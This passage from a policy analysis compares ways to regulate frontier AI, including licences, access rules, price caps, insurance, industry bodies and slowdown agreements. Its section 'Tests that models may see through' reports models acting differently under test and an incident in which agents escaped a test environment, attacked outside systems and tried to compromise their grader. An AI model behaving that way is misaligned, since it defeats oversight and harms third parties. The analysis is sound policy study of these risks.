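The neutrality bill covers this case in principle, because the provider's own coding tool counts as a customer. But the regulator would have to work out what the provider charges itself. American telephone regulators faced similar questions after a 1996 law opened their industry to competition. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* describes how the federal regulator went from managing monopolies to acting as a referee, deciding, among other things, whether the fees for connecting networks were "just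 and reasonable".

Separating models from applications would remove the provider's reason to favour its own tool. *After the AI Crash* does not recommend this, because it considers the two markets too new and too closely connected to split. It recommends separating software from data centres, which would not have prevented the dispute between Anthropic and Windsurf.

A neutrality rule also has to let providers treat customers differently for safety reasons. OpenAI, for example, sells its cybersecurity model only to customers it has checked. The bill allows this where the aim is to prevent malicious or illegal activity. But a provider might cite security when it really wants to exclude a competitor, and a regulator would need enough technical knowledge to tell the difference.

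Ramzanali and Rajan think Congress is the best route to such a rule. The FTC could try to write one under its existing powers, but they expect companies would challenge it in court. Antitrust cases would deal with one provider at a time, and providers have little reason to adopt neutrality voluntarily. In December 2026, Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* called on Congress to create a new expert agency instead of stretching laws written for other industries.

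### Could regulation protect the largest companies?

Companies sometimes ask for utility regulation because it protects them. In the early twentieth century, many Americans wanted their cities to own the local electricity company. To prevent this, private electricity companies promoted state regulation of monopolies (Phenomenal World, 2026). They accepted state control of their prices and kept their businesses.

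The same could happen in AI. A provider guaranteed a return on its training costs would have less reason to worry about a cheaper rival. It would also know more than the regulator about what training should cost, and the regulator's staff might hope to work for it later. Entry licences are a particular danger because they could shut out newcomers, as the Civil Aeronautics Board's controls on entry did. Sitaraman and Narechania suggest that licences could also prevent wasteful investment in models and protect safety.

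Sitaraman answers that a rule can benefit companies without being a sign of capture. Utility law has always had several aims, including helping an industry grow, making its service reliable and preventing abuses of power. Narechania and Sitaraman add that agencies have to consult the public and can write rules before harm occurs, while courts usually act afterwards. They also expect equal access rules to help new companies, as similar rules for internet connections did.

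These reasons suggest that regulation can work, but they don't show how to keep a regulator independent. The choice of regulatory tool probably matters more. Equal-access rules give newcomers something they need, so large providers would gain little by capturing the agency that enforces them, except to weaken the rules. An agency that controls prices or licenses entry can decide who makes money, so the companies it regulates would gain much more by capturing it. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that even rules for checking users could make it harder for new companies to enter.

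### Foreign providers

An American regulator could control what American companies charge, but not the price of a model downloaded from a Chinese developer's website. If the rules made American models more expensive or slower to improve, some customers would switch to providers the rules don't cover. Supporters of the large American companies argue that this would help China win a contest over AI.

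Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *National Security Case for AI* (2024) replies that a few unrestrained companies are a poor foundation for national security. It recommends publicly owned AI infrastructure and utility rules that increase competition among private providers. Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, objects in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that papers of this kind often rely on ideas six months out of date. The criticism would apply more strongly to a regulator that needed most of a year to set a price.

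The objection is strongest against price control and weakest against neutrality, which places little burden on a provider unless it wants to favour its own products. Foreign competition also makes price control less necessary, since a provider can't charge much more than a foreign rival with an equally good model. A government can require foreign companies to follow its rules when they sell within its borders, but it can do little about a model people have already downloaded.

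The European Union's Digital Markets Act stops large digital platforms from favouring their own products. Ramzanali and Wheeler think it would suit AI models well, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

Bryson's more ambitious reply is a treaty under which participating countries would tax AI companies together and penalise or boycott those that broke the rules. Governments could join or leave quickly, but their share of the tax would give them a reason to stay. Decisions would need the support of governments representing about 70% of the population covered, and no single country could block them. But the leading providers are American and Chinese. Without the United States and China, the treaty could set conditions for selling AI to its members' citizens but not control how companies develop their models.

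## Which combined regimes could be applied to frontier AI, and what would each change?

In the base case, the safety measure costs a company $20 million a year and saves it only $10 million, although it prevents $50 million of harm. A regime can close that $10 million gap by penalizing the company for skipping the measure, by covering the measure's cost, or by making the company pay for more of the harm.

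Governments could apply five designs to frontier AI: a safety licence that leaves prices unregulated, regulated access to models, a price cap that lets companies pass on approved safety costs, payment for verified safety, and compulsory insurance or membership of an industry body. The table compares a company that takes the safety measure with one that skips it. The assumed chance that inspectors catch a company without the measure is 20% each year. Under licensing, a company that is caught has its sales suspended for six months, which costs it $100 million. Under an industry body, it is fined $75 million. The payment for verified safety is assumed to be $15 million a year, and the insurance to cover the full $5 billion of harm.

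| Design | What changes for the company | Gain or loss from the measure | What could go wrong | Gain or loss then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regime | Nothing | −$10 million | – | – |
| Safety licence, free prices | Skipping the measure costs an average of $20 million a year | +$10 million | Inspectors never notice | −$10 million |
| Regulated access to models | None of these numbers | −$10 million | – | – |
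| Price cap with pass-through | Customers pay the $20 million | +$10 million | Customers leave for cheaper rivals | −$10 million |
| Payment for verified safety | It receives $15 million a year | +$5 million | Companies without the measure are paid too | −$10 million |
| Compulsory insurance | Its premium reflects $5 billion of harm instead of $1 billion | +$30 million | Insurers can't tell who has taken the measure | −$20 million |
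| Industry body | Skipping the measure costs an average of $15 million a year | +$5 million | Members don't enforce their rules | −$10 million |

Larger fines or payments would improve the results in the third column but not those in the last one.

### A safety licence with free prices

Under a licence like an airline's, the government sets the safety standard and can stop sales, while the company sets its own prices. Because rivals also have to pay for the safety measures the standard requires, a careful company can raise its price without losing many customers.

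Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for regulating AI as the FAA regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check each powerful model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's plan would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

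ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would give the government a larger role. Its blueprint covers companies that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would write its own safety framework to meet federal standards, and government examiners would check both the framework and the company's conduct. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use for 72 hours, after which they would have to ask a court to extend the halt.

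ARI would also let the regulator raise the standard when one company shows that a stronger measure works, and would never allow less protection than before. In the base case, this rewards the company that goes first. Adopting the measure when no other company does costs it $10 million a year, but once every company has to adopt it, each gains about $8 million.

The United States already has something close to a licence, though no law created it. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's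 safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

To get the order lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. The administration reportedly finished its review framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered.

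Secrecy raises legal objections and also weakens the incentive to invest in safety. A licence encourages a safety measure only if the measure makes suspension less likely. If the chance of suspension is 20% with or without the measure, a company that takes it again loses $10 million. Providers can still learn from the Fable case, such as the value of fixing known gaps in their safeguards, but they can't plan years of safety work around rules they haven't seen. The order could lead to clearer rules, because it also sets up a government benchmark for dangerous abilities. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a mandatory system would need such a benchmark.

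Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Providers don't need approval before releasing a model, but the European Commission can require them to withdraw it and can fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue. For the base-case company, the maximum fine is $30 million. The threat of that fine would close the $10 million gap only if a company that skipped the measure had at least a one-in-three chance of being fined each year.

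California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the stricter state proposals failed, while the ones that became law mostly match what companies already did.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for mandatory testing but no licence requirement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but could not block their release. The company would have to publish the findings and its response. This disclosure does little to reduce risks to people other than the company's customers.

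### Regulated access to models

A regulator could instead treat models like railway track or electricity wires, and require providers to serve competing applications on equal terms. The draft neutrality bill would require this. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, suggests that Congress consider breaking up the giant AI companies to prevent conflicts of interest.

Neither rule changes any number in the base case, so the measure still loses money.

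Dividing an industry into layers also splits responsibility for safety, as it did at Hatfield in Britain, where one company owned the track and another inspected it. An application company may assume that the provider has tested its model for a danger, while the provider assumes that the application company will filter the model's answers. An access rule therefore needs a separate safety rule that assigns each of these tasks to one company.

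### A price cap that passes on safety costs

Under this design, a regulator would cap what providers charge but let them add the cost of approved safety measures. This works for electricity wires because customers can't leave, but AI customers can. In the earlier example of close rivals, a company that raised its price alone to recover the $20 million lost the same amount in margin on lost sales, so the right to charge more would be worth little to it.

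The regulator could avoid this problem by charging every provider's customers the same levy and using the money to reimburse approved costs. British households paid the costs of failed energy suppliers in a similar way.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a safety cost. Research that stops a model from deceiving its users also makes the model easier to sell. If the base-case company persuaded the regulator that 5% of its ordinary costs were safety costs, it would recover $40 million a year from customers, four times what it gains from the real safety measure.

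A rule on how much to spend on safety has the same weakness. Thomas lists a minimum share of revenue for safety among the rules an industry body might adopt. A 2% minimum would require the base-case company to spend at least $20 million, but the company could spend it all on safety work that also pleased customers.

### Payment for verified safety

Electricity markets pay power stations to be available. A government could similarly pay AI providers for safety that an independent examiner has verified. The government would decide which safety measures to pay for, and providers would set their own prices. In the base case, a payment of $15 million a year makes the safety measure profitable and prevents $50 million of harm.

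The payment also rewards a company that only pretends to have taken the measure. That company collects $15 million and spends nothing, while an honest company gains $5 million. If examiners have a 20% chance of catching the cheat, it must lose at least $50 million when caught, including the returned payment, or cheating will be more profitable on average than honesty. Penalties of that size may be hard to collect, as PJM found after the 2022 storm.

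Paying providers for availability could make them less cautious, as delay payments could have made Railtrack. A provider that suspected its model was misbehaving would lose money by taking it offline to check, so the payment scheme should not count safety shutdowns as downtime.

Governments can also reward safety through what they buy. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. If the government accounted for 5% of the base-case company's sales and would buy only from companies that had taken the measure, the company would keep $10 million of margin by taking it, just enough to close the gap. This needs no new regulator, but it has little effect on a provider that sells almost nothing to the government.

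### Compulsory insurance

A law could require providers to insure against the harm their models might do. The government would set the amount of cover, and insurers would set the premiums and inspect the companies. This produces the largest gain in the table because it makes companies pay for harm to outsiders. It also produces the largest loss when an insurer charges every company the same premium, because that removes even a company's original reason to take care.

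Insurers may not be willing to cover enough. Thomas notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, while cover for a single commercial aircraft ranges from $750 million to $2 billion. In the base case, the insured harm must reach $2 billion before the measure pays for itself. A $500 million policy would merely replace half of the losses the company already bears.

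Insurers would also have to judge risks that they have never seen. In cybersecurity, the information they need is often secret or out of date. After years of failure, cyber insurers reduced their customers' risk, but mostly by requiring basic precautions such as prompt software updates. Insurance might therefore do more to correct AI companies' worst practices than to improve their best ones.

### An industry body under public oversight

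American stockbrokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by the industry. It writes rules, inspects its members and can expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

Thomas would turn the Frontier Model Forum, to which most leading developers already belong, into a similar body for AI. Congress would make membership compulsory. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and a new federal agency would have the final say. Minor changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, though the agency could reverse them later. The industry knows more about its models than officials do, and it can pay experts more.

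Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also proposed a body modelled on FINRA. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development (Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026)). Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering such a body under the SEC.

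Voluntary membership doesn't close the gap in the base case, since a company that expected a fine could leave. The same applies to the accord that President Trump signed with executives of six AI companies on September 29. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and an independent committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Outside auditors may find problems that managers don't want to hear about, but the accord sets no penalty for ignoring them.

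Even with compulsory membership, the companies might write rules that suit themselves. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports critics' concern that start-ups lack the lawyers and security teams to get through demanding certification. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so compliance costs would keep few companies out. This addresses the burden on start-ups better than the risk that a few companies control the rules. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen, and a handful of them could dominate it.

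### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system with a stronger reward. A government commission would license several private regulators. An AI company that met one regulator's standards could not be sued for harm customers caused by misusing its models, unless the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball argues that nobody can sue a telephone company over a fraud committed by phone, and that AI will be just as basic to the economy.

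Suppose half of the $1 billion that an accident costs the base-case company is compensation for customers' misuse. Without certification or the measure, accidents cost the company an average of $20 million a year. If the private regulator requires the measure for certification, the company pays $20 million for it and still loses $5 million to accidents. The total is $25 million, so the company is better off without certification. If the regulator overlooks the measure, certification halves the amount the company would save by adopting it. Protection from lawsuits therefore improves safety only where the certifier's standards are good and the lawsuits it prevents are expensive. Ball suggests that the protection might end above a certain level of harm, which would preserve the company's reason to prevent the worst accidents.

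The proposal draws on "regulatory markets", an idea from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, companies must choose a licensed private regulator but can switch to another. The regulators then compete to find cheaper and better ways to check safety, but they could also compete by being lenient. Ball would discourage leniency by removing legal protection from all of a private regulator's clients if the regulator lost its licence. Thomas doubts that this would create much pressure in a body with only a few members.

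ARI would allow private examiners only after the government had certified that enough good ones existed. In the final phase of its plan, a company would choose one examiner and the government would assign a second. Fees would pass through a public fund, and no examiner could depend on a single company for too much of its income. A company's certification would give it no legal protection.

### Which plans control prices?

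None of these rules and plans controls the price of a model. Axios's *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis agreed on regulating only the few models that could cause catastrophic harm, and disagreed mainly about who should have final authority.

| Rule or plan | Closest design | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| US practice since June 2026 | Safety licence with unpublished criteria | The Commerce Department, through export controls |
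| White House accord | Self-regulation with outside auditors | The company |
| EU AI Act | Safety duties backed by fines | The European Commission, by requiring withdrawal |
| Anthropic | Safety licence | The government, after independent tests |
| ARI | Safety licence with government examiners | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
| OpenAI | Mandatory test without a licence | The company |
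| Google DeepMind | Industry body, voluntary at first | The company, while reviews are voluntary |
| Thomas | Industry body with compulsory membership | The body or its supervising agency |
| Ball | Voluntary certification | The company |
| Hadfield and Clark | Competing private regulators | The regulator the company chose |

Most of these plans therefore resemble aviation more than electricity, and they depend on holding all the important rivals to the same standard.

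### Tests that models may see through

Any regime that rewards or punishes safety must measure it. Safety is harder to measure in an AI model than in an aircraft, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test, or may interfere with the test. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, and they also tried to compromise the system grading them.

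Let W be what a company gains by passing a test, whether that is a payment, an insurance discount or permission to sell. Let p₁ be its chance of passing with the measure and p₀ its chance without it. The measure pays only if

W × (p₁ − p₀) > $10 million

If a company passes the test 95% of the time with the measure and 60% without it, W has to be at least $29 million. If models learn to look safe in tests, and companies without the measure pass 90% of the time, that minimum rises to $200 million, the company's whole yearly profit. Raising W can't fully make up for a test that is easier to fool, and it gives companies more reason to train for the test.

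Regulators can rely less on tests if they watch how a company works. Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. ARI would send in standing teams like those the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks. They could check whether the company had done the safety work it described, or had left out a test that went badly. But evaluators who spend years at a company may come to see things its way, so ARI would rotate them and restrict job moves between the teams and the company.

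### Enough people to check

The FAA had too few inspectors when airlines multiplied after 1978. An AI regulator could face a similar shortage because companies release new models every few months. OpenAI accepts that CAISI must grow before it can take on mandatory evaluations, and says the agency needs faster hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computers.

Its plan also lets a company release a model without penalty if CAISI doesn't finish evaluating it by a deadline. This protects companies from a slow agency, but it means that cutting the agency's budget would let companies release more untested models. Under a strict licence, a staff shortage would instead delay every release. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost each company $10 million.

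Industry fees could pay for a capable regulator. FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion a year, and a 1% fee on OpenAI's revenue alone would raise about $500 million. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, since many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Thomas proposes that companies lend staff to the industry body's technical committees, which would bring in expertise but make the body's independence harder to protect.

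### Foreign and open-weight models

A common standard protects careful companies only if it covers their rivals. In the earlier example, each company lost only about 1% of its sales when all raised their prices by 2%. But if customers can switch to models that the standard doesn't cover, the elasticity might be −3. Each company would then lose 6% of its sales, or $12 million of margin, more than the $10 million it saves in accident losses.

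Customers do have such alternatives. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. OpenRouter's users are not typical of all customers, but in May CAISI judged one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be only about eight months behind the leading models.

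The body Hassabis proposed would test foreign as well as American models, both open and closed (PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*). But no regulator can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A government might also ban cloud companies from hosting untested models, but people could still run them on their own machines.

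Suspending a licence, withholding a payment or raising a premium has no effect on a foreign developer that gives its model away. Liability can apply to a domestic developer of open models, but Ball warns that such a developer might be held responsible however careful it was, because it could always have been safer by keeping the weights private.

### Agreements to slow down

Companies could also try to solve the problem themselves. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow the development of more capable models until safety research caught up, and Altman and Elon Musk joined him. In the earlier example of two companies about to launch, an agreement could achieve what neither company would do alone.

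American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as such an agreement. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Within days of Amodei's essay, a lawsuit alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI had made an illegal agreement that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

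Competition authorities are suspicious of agreements to slow down because they can save companies money without making anything safer. Suppose two companies each spend $100 million a year on new versions, mainly to stop customers from moving to the other. If they agree to release half as many, each might save $50 million, while customers wait longer for better models. The companies could describe this agreement in the same words as one that does improve safety.

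Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Some experts agreed, noting that antitrust officials have long allowed companies to share information about cybersecurity. Sharing test results is therefore much easier to defend than agreeing on release dates.

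Politicians have not settled whether to give AI companies an antitrust exemption. Some senators tried to add one to a defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The Trump administration is hostile to the idea, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Khan, the former FTC chair, objects to letting AI companies coordinate their own slowdown because she thinks it hands control to the people whose haste and conflicts of interest created the danger. She compares it with Meta, which began overseeing itself around 2018. Juries later heard that, while doing so, Meta concealed evidence that its products harmed children. Khan wants officials to enforce existing laws on defective products, negligence and consumer protection, and Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision.

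Khan does not mention that Amodei had already called for an agency with the power to block releases. But the objection is still strong if the exemption is granted before the agency is created, or if the agency is never created. Existing law also does too little to deter a company that could not pay for a catastrophe it caused.

A government could order every company to test for three months, which would achieve a joint slowdown without any agreement between competitors. An industry body could do the same if Congress created it and a public agency approved its rules. FINRA coordinates rival brokers this way without breaking antitrust law. Until either arrangement is set up, which would take time, a narrow antitrust waiver would be safer if officials attended the talks, the companies published what they agreed, and the waiver expired on a fixed date. The waiver would also have to exclude discussion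 of prices and customers, which no safety measure in these plans requires.
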